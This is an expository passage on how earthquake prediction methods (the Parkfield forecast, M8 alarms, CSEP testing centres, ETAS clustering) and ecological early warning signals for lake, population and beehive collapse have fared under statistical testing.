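Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast the next one for January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either way. The US Geological Survey, where Bakun and Lindh worked, officially adopted the forecast, and the public version was that the earthquake should come before 1993.

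Bakun and Lindh's narrow range of predicted dates depended on how they treated the 1934 earthquake. The five gaps between earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, so the 1934 earthquake came about a decade early and the next one came on schedule. They argued that the fault breaks when stress reaches a fixed limit, though a nearby shock can occasionally set it off sooner. Because an earthquake in their model could come early but never late, they left 1934 out when they fitted a line to the dates.

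With all five gaps included, the standard deviation is about seven years, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 1966 to 2010 for the next earthquake. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, but five gaps are too few to justify a much narrower one. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the official window closed.

By then Parkfield was one of the most closely monitored places in the world. Scientists had reason to hope for a short-term warning, because an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and a magnitude 5.1 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main shock in both 1934 and 1966. The Survey installed lasers that could detect a one-millimetre change in distance over several kilometres, borehole gauges that could detect a strain of one part in a billion, and a paging system to alert scientists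 within minutes.

The instruments did record one long change. Langbein, Gwyther and colleagues (1999), in *Slip-rate increase at Parkfield in 1993 detected by high-precision EDM*, reported that the rate of movement changed in 1993 and stayed different for at least five years. This may have been part of the build-up to the earthquake, but it began 11 years beforehand and nobody could have used it to predict the date.

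The instruments at Parkfield recorded almost no warning signs in the final weeks before the 2004 earthquake. *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field* (2006) found no consistent acceleration of strain or underground water pressure from weeks to seconds beforehand. Strain rates changed slightly at a few sites in the last 24 hours, but the changes were not significant and did not have the expected form. The expected magnitude 5 foreshock did not occur, and the rupture ran northwest along the fault, whereas those of 1934 and 1966 had run southeast. Bakun and the other project scientists concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

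An earthquake of the size forecast in 1985 struck Parkfield in 2004, and some people count this as a partial success. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) disagree because no significant earthquake occurred near Parkfield within the forecast window, the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the forecast, and a simple null model would have led people to expect it anyway. They also consider the 1985 forecast too vague in several respects to count as a prediction.

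Many seismologists believed that each section of a plate boundary has its own typical large earthquake, which recurs at fairly regular intervals, so a section that has gone a long time without one is due. In 1989 Stuart Nishenko published probabilities on this basis for sections around the Pacific. After five years Kagan and Jackson scored them in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*. The forecast implied 9.2 earthquakes of at least the typical size, but only two had occurred. If 9.2 were the true average, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 190.

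### Thirty years of M8 alarms

The M8 algorithm, which Vladimir Keilis-Borok and Vladimir Kossobokov developed in Moscow in the 1980s, is the subject of the longest-running prospective test of earthquake alarms. It tracks the number of smaller earthquakes in each of a set of large overlapping circles, how fast that number is changing and how strongly the earthquakes cluster. When most of these measures are unusually high, it issues a five-year alarm for that circle. The version for earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above uses 262 circles with a radius of 668 km, mostly around the Pacific, and the researchers update the alarms every six months.

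*A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8* (Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey, 1992) set out the rules for the test. The rules required that anyone be able to run the program, that all adjustable settings be fixed beforehand, that the program itself resolve any ambiguity in the data, and that the testers state a null hypothesis in advance. These rules were stricter than those adopted for the Financial Bubble Experiment 17 years later.

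The M8 prediction algorithm did well at first. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms*, by the M8 team, reports that all five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more that struck the test area from 1992 to 1997 fell inside M8's alarms. The alarms covered 36% of the space and time, weighted by how often earthquakes happen in each place. Random alarms with the same coverage would catch all five about 0.6% of the time. For magnitude 7.5 and above, M8 caught 10 of 19 earthquakes with 40% coverage, which random alarms would match or beat almost one time in five.

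*Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) lists every earthquake up to 2009, so the later years can be separated from the first six. The last column assumes that the alarms covered 35% throughout, which is near the middle of the paper's estimates.

| Period | Earthquakes of magnitude 8+ | Inside an alarm | Expected from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1997 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
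| 1998 to 2009 | 17 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Whole period | 21 | 11 | 7.4 |

After 1997, M8 did hardly better than guessing. Most of its advantage over the whole period comes from the first four earthquakes. Splitting the record after seeing it exaggerates the contrast, but the later years show no sign of the skill that the first ones suggested. For the whole period, Molchan and Romashkova estimate about a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, or 8% with a cautious allowance for uncertainty in the alarm coverage.

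The number of earthquakes to count is open to dispute. M8 uses the largest magnitude that the US catalogue gives for each earthquake, and the magnitudes it gives for one earthquake can differ by several tenths. A 1995 earthquake near the Kuril Islands was listed at magnitude 8.0 until 1997 and then at 7.9. The M8 website still listed it as a success, but Molchan and Romashkova left it out, so the table has four earthquakes in the first period and the M8 team had five.

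The largest earthquake left out is the magnitude 9 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004. Molchan and Romashkova exclude it because M8 uses larger circles for larger target earthquakes, and a circle suited to magnitude 9 would be comparable in size to a hemisphere. This follows from M8's design, but nobody had specified an upper magnitude limit before the earthquake. With a stricter limit of 8.5, the score becomes 10 out of 18, and the probability of doing this well by chance is 3.7%, or 6.4% on the cautious estimate. One more hit would have made the cautious figure 3.8%, and one more miss would have made it 9.4%.

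The dispute over the null model concerns the 35% of earthquakes that random alarms would be expected to catch. Estimating this share requires knowing how often magnitude 8 earthquakes strike in each circle, and there are too few to count. The M8 team therefore used the locations of much smaller earthquakes. Marzocchi, Sandri and Boschi (2003), in *On the validation of earthquake-forecasting models*, argued that M8's skill was very likely significantly overestimated and preferred to use only earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above. Molchan and Romashkova tried both methods on M8's actual alarms and estimated that random alarms would catch 36.2% and 36.3% of earthquakes, so this objection makes little difference in practice. They also pointed out that there were only 238 of the larger earthquakes, fewer than four for each circle-sized area, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

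In *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008), Luen and Stark showed that a crude rule can pass tests of this kind. Their rule was to predict, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. It caught only about 5% of earthquakes, but under a null model that shuffled the times of earthquakes, the chance of doing so well was less than 1 in 1,000. The rule worked because real earthquakes cluster and the shuffled ones do not. Luen and Stark concluded that a method should have to beat simple rules like theirs, since beating randomness is too easy.

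Some of M8's success may have a similarly simple cause. In *Quantifying the M8 algorithm*, Wang, Vere-Jones and colleagues (2007) found a significant relation between the algorithm's measures and the number of large earthquakes, but thought this relation might come largely from slow changes in the number of deep earthquakes. If so, forecasters could track those changes directly.

The M8 team still considers the test a success, and reported in 2020 that it could reject random guessing with more than 99% confidence. Even if the team is right, the alarms are hard to use. Molchan and Romashkova concede that few people would use an alarm zone 1,300 km across, but defend the experiment as evidence that large earthquakes are partly predictable.

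### The southern California alarm

Keilis-Borok also led a group, including Shebalin, that tried to shorten the warning to months. *Reverse Detection of Short-Term Earthquake Precursors* describes their algorithm, which reverses the usual order of the search. The algorithm first looks for a chain of small earthquakes that quickly spreads over a long distance, then checks whether the area around the chain has shown suspicious patterns over the previous years. If enough of these patterns exceed their thresholds, it declares a nine-month alarm.

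The group became famous in 2003, when it claimed to have predicted a magnitude 8 earthquake off Japan in September and a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at San Simeon, California, in December. Early in 2004 it announced that an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more would strike a 12,000-square-mile area of the southern Californian desert by 5 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Strong Quake Predicted to Hit Desert by Sept. 5* (2004), the state's earthquake prediction council called the method a legitimate approach to research but said that nobody had substantiated its physical basis, and advised against special public measures. Because the area is so active, the council estimated the probability of such an earthquake occurring by chance at about 10%.

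The predicted California earthquake did not occur by the deadline, as Lee (2004) reported in *Predicted California quake never occurs*. An earthquake struck Parkfield 23 days after the deadline, but it was outside the prediction area and too small to count.

One false alarm is weak evidence against a method that was never claimed to be certain. Zechar and Zhuang evaluated all 29 alarms that the group issued from 2003 to 2009, using a score that works like a bet. The forecaster stakes one credit on each alarm and loses it if no earthquake occurs. If one does, the forecaster wins (1 − p)/p credits, where p is the chance of success estimated from past earthquake rates. Zechar and Zhuang put p at 9% for the southern California alarm, so a hit would have earned about ten credits.

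The result depends on four contested alarms. The group first presented the Japanese alarm in July 2003, as a retrospective success for an earthquake that May, and gave it no end date. For San Simeon, Zechar and Zhuang found a memo that described an area preparing for a major earthquake but did not explicitly state a time window or define the target. The Los Angeles Times' *Prediction of Quake Gets Experts Talking* describes a firmer forecast, with documents and verbal advisories that specified the magnitude, a nine-month window and a 310-mile stretch of the state. The group issued the third alarm, for an earthquake off Japan in August 2005, after the event because the catalogue data arrived late. The fourth alarm had a magnitude threshold of 5.5, and the Italian earthquake measured 5.7 on one scale but only 5.2 on the scale the group had named.

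The method shows significant skill if the San Simeon and August 2005 alarms are counted, but does slightly worse than chance without them. Based on past earthquake rates, the two alarms had a 2.3% and a 2.6% chance of success, so they would earn about 43 and 37 credits, enough to offset 80 failures. Three of the ten undisputed target earthquakes fell inside alarms. The seven that did not included the one that devastated L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009.

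### How the testing centres work

Because of these arguments about wording, magnitude scales and late data, seismologists decided to agree on the rules in advance. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began work in 2007, runs forecasts in shared testing centres. *On the validation process of CSEP/RELM experiments* (Marzocchi and Lombardi, 2009) describes the process as running all the codes at the same time to forecast earthquakes in a defined region, then comparing the forecasts using a set of tests.

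A researcher gives the testing centre a program, and the centre runs it without the researcher's help. Nobody may then adjust it, and an improved version enters as a new model with no record. The program divides the region into small cells, often a tenth of a degree wide, and calculates the expected number of earthquakes of each magnitude in each cell. The centre stores this forecast before the test period begins. Everyone also agrees beforehand which catalogue will supply the earthquakes and which magnitudes count.

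Consistency tests check whether the observed earthquakes are plausible if the forecast is right. The number test is the simplest. If a model forecasts 20 earthquakes and 31 happen, the usual Poisson formula, which treats earthquakes as independent, gives about a 1.4% chance of at least that many, and the model fails. Other tests do the same for locations and magnitudes. Because earthquakes cluster, a single large one can add a dozen aftershocks and make a model fail even if its long-term rate is right.

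Comparison tests ask which of two models did better. For models A and B that expect λ_A and λ_B earthquakes in a cell, the information gain per earthquake is

G = (1/N) × [Σ ln(λ_A/λ_B) − (Λ_A − Λ_B)]

where the sum runs over the cells in which the N earthquakes struck, and Λ_A and Λ_B are the total numbers expected. The second part penalises a model that scores well only by expecting more earthquakes everywhere. If two models expect the same total but A gave every cell that had an earthquake twice the rate B did, G is ln 2, or 0.69.

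The first full test began before CSEP existed. Seven research groups supplied five-year forecasts of California earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above, covering January 2006 to the end of 2010, and 31 such earthquakes occurred. The best forecast, by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, assumed that large earthquakes would strike where small ones already had. It smoothed the locations of earthquakes as small as magnitude 2 since 1981 into a map. Its rates did not change with time, so it gave no warning of when earthquakes would strike.

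Researchers then tried to improve on that map by multiplying it by maps from other models, including some that used fault data. Several combinations did significantly better on past earthquakes. CSEP researchers scored 16 of them on the 40 target earthquakes that struck from 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than the original map. The weights in the combinations had been fitted to a few years of data and did not suit the next ten.

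### What clustering can forecast

Models that change from day to day have done better than fixed maps over short periods, and they rely on aftershocks. The standard one is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, as an infected person can infect others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K·10^(α(M_i − M₀)) / (t − t_i + c)^p

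Here μ is the steady background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake i, with magnitude M_i and time t_i. M₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. K and α set how many aftershocks an earthquake produces and how steeply that number rises with its magnitude. The constant c is a short time, often minutes or hours, and p is close to 1, so ten days after an earthquake its aftershocks arrive at roughly a tenth of the first day's rate. The full version also spreads each contribution over the surrounding area.

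The model treats foreshocks, main shocks and aftershocks alike. An earthquake usually triggers smaller ones, because smaller ones are more common, but occasionally it triggers a larger one, and the first is then called a foreshock. The same clustering produced the apparent acceleration in the artificial catalogues. Hardebeck and colleagues suspected that accelerating moment release would predict earthquakes no better than models that use clustering directly.

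A rough calculation shows how much warning this gives. If a stretch of fault produces a magnitude 7 earthquake every 150 years on average, the chance of one in any given week is about 0.013%. In California, an earthquake has very roughly a 5% chance of setting off one at least as large within a week, and each step up in magnitude is ten times rarer. After a magnitude 6 earthquake nearby, the chance of a magnitude 7 within a week is therefore about 0.5%. That is about 40 times the usual chance, but in about 199 of 200 such cases no magnitude 7 follows within the week.

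In September 2016 a swarm of small earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 4.3, struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The state's earthquake prediction council (CEPEC), which had also assessed the 2004 alarm, estimated that the chance of a major earthquake on the fault over the next seven days had risen to between 0.03% and 1%. The public notice mistakenly gave the same probabilities for any earthquake larger than 4.3, which was far more likely than a major one. No major earthquake followed, as was very likely under the council's estimate.

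Italy has run such forecasts continuously since 2009. Its system updates a one-week forecast for the whole country every midnight and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) evaluated ten years of its output with CSEP's tests, adapted for overlapping weeks, and with the yes-or-no scores that weather forecasters use for alarms. The system's hardest test was a sequence in central Italy in 2016 and 2017 that included several large earthquakes over five months. An analysis by the system's operators found that the forecasts matched the number and locations of earthquakes well as the sequence developed. But the first large earthquake, which killed about 300 people at Amatrice, had no foreshocks, and a clustering model can't forecast a rise in risk before a sequence begins.

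### Kamchatka, July 2025

On 29 July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8, one of the ten largest ever recorded by instruments, struck off the Kamchatka peninsula in eastern Russia. Several groups have since compared it with their methods. *Virtual Real-Time (VRT) forecasting of the Kamchatka 29 July 2025 mega earthquake* (Triantafyllou, Zavyalov and colleagues, 2026) studied its foreshocks as a forecaster might have seen them at the time. A prominent foreshock of magnitude 7.4 struck nine days earlier. The rule of thumb above gives about a 0.2% chance that an earthquake of that size will trigger one of magnitude 8.8 or more within a week. A method applied only to this sequence can seem far more certain, because the sequence was chosen for study after the large earthquake had happened.

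Other forecasts existed beforehand. John Rundle's group at the University of California, Davis, uses "nowcasting", which counts the small earthquakes in a region since its last large one and ranks that count against those from past cycles. In 2018 the group gave Kamchatka a score of 70.4%, among the highest in its analysis, according to UC Davis' *Nowcasting and Kamchatka Earthquake*. The score estimates how far along the cycle is, not the chance of an earthquake by a given date. The eastern Aleutian Islands scored higher in 2018, at 77.8%, and have since risen to 81.4%. Testing that ranking will require more great earthquakes, which may take decades.

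Russian seismologists had been updating a long-term forecast for this coast since the 1960s, using Sergei Fedotov's method. *Long-Term Earthquake Prediction by S. A. Fedotov for the Kuril–Kamchatka Arc*, a review written after the earthquake, reports no deaths and no mass destruction, and attributes this largely to preparations such as strengthened buildings. Strengthened buildings protect people whenever an earthquake comes, so a forecast that identifies the place can save lives even if it can't give the year.

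## Collapse in lakes and bee colonies

Ecologists can deliberately push a small lake towards collapse and leave a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, whereas seismologists have to wait for the next large earthquake. Ecology therefore has some of the best-controlled tests of early warning signals. It also has decades of routine measurements from unmanipulated lakes and seas.

Shallow lakes are the standard example of ecosystem collapse. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place and keep algae in check. If fertiliser washes in from farmland, algae multiply and shade the plants. Once the plants have died, wind stirs up the mud and the water stays murky. Reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear have gone. Such a lake has a tipping point, so in theory critical slowing down should give a warning before it collapses.

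### From measurements to a warning

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) gathered the usual techniques in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, a toolbox that many later tests have used. An analyst first chooses what to measure, such as algae levels or water clarity, and how often.

Algae grow every summer and may increase slowly over the years, and neither pattern reflects recovery from disturbances. The analyst therefore detrends the data next, fitting a smooth curve and keeping only the differences between the data and the curve. If the curve is too stiff, part of the slow trend remains, so neighbouring measurements look alike and autocorrelation appears high. A curve that is too flexible removes the slow fluctuations that make up the signal.

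The analyst then calculates the variance and autocorrelation inside a window. A rolling window has a fixed length, often half the record, and slides forward one measurement at a time. An expanding window starts with a minimum amount of data and grows with each new measurement. Both produce a new series for each statistic that shows how it has changed.

The usual measure of whether that series is rising is Kendall's τ:

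τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of values, C is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, and D is the number in which it is lower. If the variance in five successive windows is 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. τ is 1 if the values rise at every step and about 0 if there is no trend.

The last step is to decide how large τ must be to count as a warning, since overlapping windows often produce a large τ by chance. Careful analysts simulate a few hundred series that behave like the real one but approach no critical point, then check whether the real τ is among the highest 5%. Boettiger and Hastings warn against a simpler check that shuffles the measurements into random order. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation that any natural series has, so the real series looks unusual even if it is not approaching a critical point.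 They also point out that interpolating to fill gaps in a record adds autocorrelation.

With an expanding window, the analyst can instead raise an alarm when an indicator climbs well above its own past average. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that, in laboratory populations, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead but more than 50% false positives. With two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, and the method still detected up to 65% of the collapses.

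O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, measured how much the choice of data preparation matters. They combined four ways of handling the trend with four ways of handling the seasons, including doing nothing, and applied all 16 combinations to plankton records. No single combination was best for all five families of methods they tested; four different ones were each best for at least one family.

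### Bass in Peter Lake

The strongest evidence for the signals comes from two neighbouring lakes in northern Michigan. Small fish dominated Peter Lake and ate its zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Paul Lake already had plenty of largemouth bass, which eat small fish. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to turn Peter Lake into a bass lake slowly enough to watch for warnings. Peter Lake started with 39 adult bass, and they added 12 in July 2008 and another 30 in summer 2009. By late August 2009 the bass had produced about 1,300 young. They added no fish to Paul Lake, which served as the reference.

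Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. Each day the researchers calculated the indicators from the previous 28 days of data. For much of the summer of 2009, Peter Lake's variance was far higher than Paul Lake's, and for most of July its autocorrelation was close to 1. Both signs returned in the first half of the 2010 season. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll.

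This design avoids selection on the outcome, because the researchers chose the lake before anything had happened to it. A computer model of the lake, published before they added the first bass, had also predicted the signals. Paul Lake had the same weather and showed no such changes, so a hot summer or a storm can't explain them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* described the result as a "validated statistical early warning system" that needed intense and continuous monitoring.

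"Validated" is too strong a word for a result from one lake. Carpenter and colleagues reported signals more than a year before the change in the food web was complete, so they measured the lead time from the end of the change. When the signals appeared in 2009, the small fish were already declining and the young bass had hatched or were about to. A manager who saw the signals would have learned that a change was under way, which is useful but weaker than a forecast of a change still to come.

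The researchers wrote that they had designed the experiment to make detection as likely as possible. They pushed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a similar lake beside it for comparison, which few managers have.

### Stopping an algal bloom

The same group later added nutrients to lakes to trigger algal blooms. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* reports on six such additions, five of which led to blooms. Four of the blooms came after a warning from at least one indicator. This is a lenient test, because the researchers tracked several indicators and any of them could have given a warning by chance.

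A later experiment acted on the warning. The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* describes how a team led by environmental scientist Michael Pace gradually added nutrients to one lake, added them continuously to a second and left a third alone. The team stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its indicators crossed boundaries set beforehand. The algae there soon declined to about the level of the untouched lake, while the continuously enriched lake had a large bloom. Pace said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

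This is the closest thing in ecology to a full prospective test, because the team fixed the alarm rule in advance and acted on it before anyone knew the outcome. The warning came early enough for action to work, at least in a small lake where the people causing the problem could stop it overnight, which is faster than a farming region could cut its runoff.

The experiment does not show that the indicators worked better than a simpler rule. Algae tend to decline when nutrient additions stop, whatever the reason for stopping. Stopping as soon as chlorophyll passed a fixed level might also have worked, but the experiment did not test that rule in any lake.

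Results from the wider set of experiments are mixed. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) reported no warnings in the reference lake, but few alarms before weak blooms. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pooled years with and without added nutrients, which makes it possible to count false alarms. Depending on what the sensors measured, alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation did not give true alarms at a higher rate than false ones for any measured quantity.

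Variance can rise without critical slowing down, for example when there is more algae to fluctuate, so the standard deviation may be a useful warning of algal blooms without being evidence of an approaching critical point. Signals calculated from differences between places in a lake have also been inconsistent. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) found them before a bloom and not in the reference lake, but they gave little or no warning in the later experiment.

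### Populations that collapsed by bad luck

Whole-lake experiments are rare and expensive, so most researchers have looked for the signals in records of past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings built a simulation to find out what this does to the results. In their model a population of n animals has births and deaths at the rates

births = Kn²/(n² + h²), deaths = en + a

where K, h, e and a are constants. When animals are scarce, births fall faster than deaths, as can happen if mates are hard to find. The population therefore has a threshold. Above it numbers return to a healthy level, and below it they dwindle to zero.

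Boettiger and Hastings kept all the constants fixed, so no population was approaching a critical point, but occasional runs of unlucky deaths carried 266 of them below the threshold. For each of these, they calculated Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation over the 500 measurements before the collapse, stopping while the population was still above the threshold. Many of the values were well above those of identical populations that had survived, so an analyst who had only the 266 collapses would have concluded that the signals worked.

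This bias arises because the further a population strays from its healthy level, the more strongly it tends to return. Only a quick succession of losses can therefore carry it across the threshold by chance. During such a run, each measurement is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. Because the run comes at the end of the record, the indicators seem to climb towards the collapse. Cutting off the last stretch of data would remove the bias, but nobody can tell where the run began in a real record, and the cut would also weaken any true signal.

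Although every population collapsed, each was still likely to recover at the time of the supposed warning, so counting these cases as successes is misleading. Raising an alarm at every similar excursion would have produced many false alarms.

Boettiger and Hastings also tried a stricter method, which fits an equation for a system drifting towards a tipping point and estimates the speed of the drift. The estimate correctly did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases. They did not claim that this method is free of the bias, and the analyst must know which kind of critical point to expect.

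### Signals in long-term records

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, tested the signals on records that they had not selected for containing a collapse. They searched 126 time series covering 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organism for abrupt changes in abundance and significant rises in variance or autocorrelation. They sorted the cases into changes with a warning, changes without a warning, and warnings without a change.

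| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change, with warning | 9% | 13% |
| Abrupt change, no warning | 38% | 40% |
| Warning, no abrupt change | 53% | 47% |

By these figures, abrupt changes followed only about 15% of the variance warnings and 21% of the autocorrelation warnings, so a manager who acted on them would usually have acted unnecessarily. Warnings preceded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the abrupt changes. The table leaves out quiet periods without a warning, which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate.

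One defence is that the signals should work only before tipping points, and that many of these changes were probably something else. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the signals on five lakes, in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States, where ecologists understood the causes of an abrupt change and had reason to suspect a tipping point. They took 16 time series that ended at the change and calculated four indicators for each: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are) and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

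In 14 of the 16 series, at least one indicator moved in the direction that theory predicts. If each indicator had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, about 15 series would have had at least one that did so. Across all 64 combinations of series and indicator, 36 moved in the predicted direction, compared with 32 expected by chance. Autocorrelation rose in ten series, the standard deviation in nine, and both in five. If the two were unrelated, they would have risen together in between five and six series on average.

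Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with 200 simulated series, using many window lengths. Only three of the 64 trends were significant for more than half of the lengths, and 32 were not significant for any. Some warnings seemed to come years ahead, but 17 trends already pointed in the expected direction in the shortest stretch of data they tried, three years. An indicator that gives a warning from the start of the record is little help in predicting when the change will come. The researchers regretted having no records from similar lakes that had not changed, which they needed to measure how often the indicators correctly give no warning.

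Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University who had done much to popularise the signals, responded in his university's magazine, Resource (2017). He said that nobody can predict when a lake will change, because chance plays a part, but that researchers can measure whether a system is losing vitality. To avoid misunderstandings, his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warning signals. The new name fits the theory better, but it also makes the claim harder to test. A rising indicator with no collapse afterwards no longer counts as a false alarm, because the lake may have been fragile and avoided collapse by chance.

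Wildlife managers face a harder problem because they don't know whether a population will collapse. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* is one of the few studies of living populations whose fate was unknown. It found no warning signals in either bird species, which could mean that neither was close to collapse or that the method missed an approaching one. According to the study, no one has worked out how large a change in an indicator should worry a manager.

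### Regime changes that were not tipping points

O'Brien and colleagues addressed two weaknesses of the earlier tests. They included lakes that had not changed, and they checked whether the changes looked like tipping points before asking whether the signals had preceded them. They used records of nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Kinneret in Israel and Kasumigaura in Japan, and treated each lake's plant plankton and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 communities.

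A plankton community had to meet four criteria to be classed as having a tipping point. Its total abundance had to change suddenly at some date. It also had to change suddenly when plotted against an index of lake conditions (water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus), because a sudden change in the conditions themselves would explain a sudden change in the plankton. The abundances had to form two clusters, and the old and new states had to overlap, meaning that either could occur under the same conditions.

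Only four of the 18 communities passed. Several changes that other ecologists had accepted as regime changes failed because they lacked a matching jump when plotted against environmental conditions or some other feature of a tipping point. In Lake Washington, near Seattle, the plant plankton passed, but the animal plankton changed abruptly in some other way.

The researchers describe this classification as a best guess. The overlap between states becomes visible only if conditions later at least partly reverse, so a lake with a real tipping point could fail the check because nobody has cleaned it up yet. Still, if most abrupt changes in lakes are not tipping points, the usual signals are unsuited to most of them, however good the statistics.

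O'Brien and colleagues then tested the signals on 44 series from communities that had passed a tipping point and 242 from communities that had not. The best family of methods, which combined many species and used an expanding window, classified 59% of series correctly with monthly data (95% interval 38% to 77%) and 71% with yearly data (47% to 87%). Both intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The classic approach, which uses one species and a rolling window, did worse than chance on yearly data, with 29% classified correctly.

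These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. For each family, the researchers kept the settings that worked best on the lakes known to have changed, to show the methods at their best. And 85% of the series came from communities without a tipping point, so always answering "no tipping point" would have been right far more often than any of the methods. The comparison is rough, because the published percentages come from a statistical model that allows for differences between lakes. Never warning is also no help to a manager, but the currency crisis alarms failed to beat the same null model.

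Even when a system is known to have a tipping point, the common early warning signals may not appear before it collapses. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in simple ecological models. Near a tipping point, a system recovers slowly in only one direction, like a marble that rolls quickly down the steep sides of a long, gently sloping valley but slowly along its floor. If disturbances mostly push the system up the sides, or if the measured quantity changes little along the floor, recovery looks normal until the collapse. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical point.

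### Neural networks on lakes they had not seen

Machine learning might avoid some of these problems, because a neural network can learn patterns that nobody has written into a formula. Researchers train the networks on simulated systems, only some of which tip, and then apply them to real data. O'Brien and colleagues criticize most earlier tests for using further simulations, plus a few real examples chosen because they were already known to contain a transition.

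They tested one such network, EWSNet, on data from their lakes. It takes a time series and estimates the chances of a tipping point, a smooth change or no change. One version was trained on raw numbers and the other on series rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. The last column of the table is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect method scores 100.

| Version and data | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
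|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, monthly | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| Raw, yearly | 88% | 94% | −6 |
| Rescaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | −11 |
| Rescaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 5 |

The raw version gave a warning for almost every series and the rescaled version for almost none, and neither distinguished the two groups. The 92% hit rate alone would make the network look excellent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the raw version may still be useful where missing a collapse is worse than acting needlessly, but an alarm that was always on would serve that purpose equally well.

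The network's developers recommend further training on data that resemble the system of interest. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to know how the network performs without it. Further training might help, but it requires examples of similar lakes that did and did not collapse, and few regions have them. The classifier that detected all 12 network collapses, described in the section on stock markets, had labelled examples of this kind.

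### Ten beehives

Honeybee colonies look like a better subject because they are small, numerous and easy to fit with sensors. Many die within a year or two of infestation by the mite *Varroa destructor*, which spreads a virus. Bees keep the inside of the hive near 35 °C in summer, so a failure to hold that temperature may be a sign that the colony is weakening. Recent studies have proposed searching hive temperatures for early warning signals. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues tested this idea in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (23 November 2026).

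They began by asking what kind of critical point a colony has. In the simplest model, H is the number of bees working inside the hive and F the number of foragers:

dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − H(α − σF/(H + F))

dF/dt = H(α − σF/(H + F)) − mF

The first term is the supply of new bees. It approaches the queen's laying rate L as the colony grows, at a pace set by w. The term in both equations is the rate at which hive bees become foragers. It rises with the constant α and falls, through σ, when there are many foragers. Foragers die at rate m. With the values used in the study (2,000 eggs a day, w = 27,000, α = 0.25 and σ = 0.75), the colony settles at about 7,400 adult bees when m is 0.25 a day, 3,300 at 0.30 and 260 at 0.35. Above about 0.355, when a forager survives less than three days on average, the colony dies out.

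This is a critical point but not a tipping point, because the healthy colony size falls smoothly to zero instead of the healthy state disappearing while the colony is still large. Recovery still slows near this point, but the falling number of bees is also an obvious warning, which may be absent in a lake near a tipping point.

The researchers then simulated the model with random disturbances and a slowly rising death rate. With about four years of data (1,600 days), the rises in variance and autocorrelation were statistically significant if measurements were frequent enough. With one year of data, the rises were not significant no matter how frequent the measurements were. Infested colonies often don't live long enough to provide the data the method requires.

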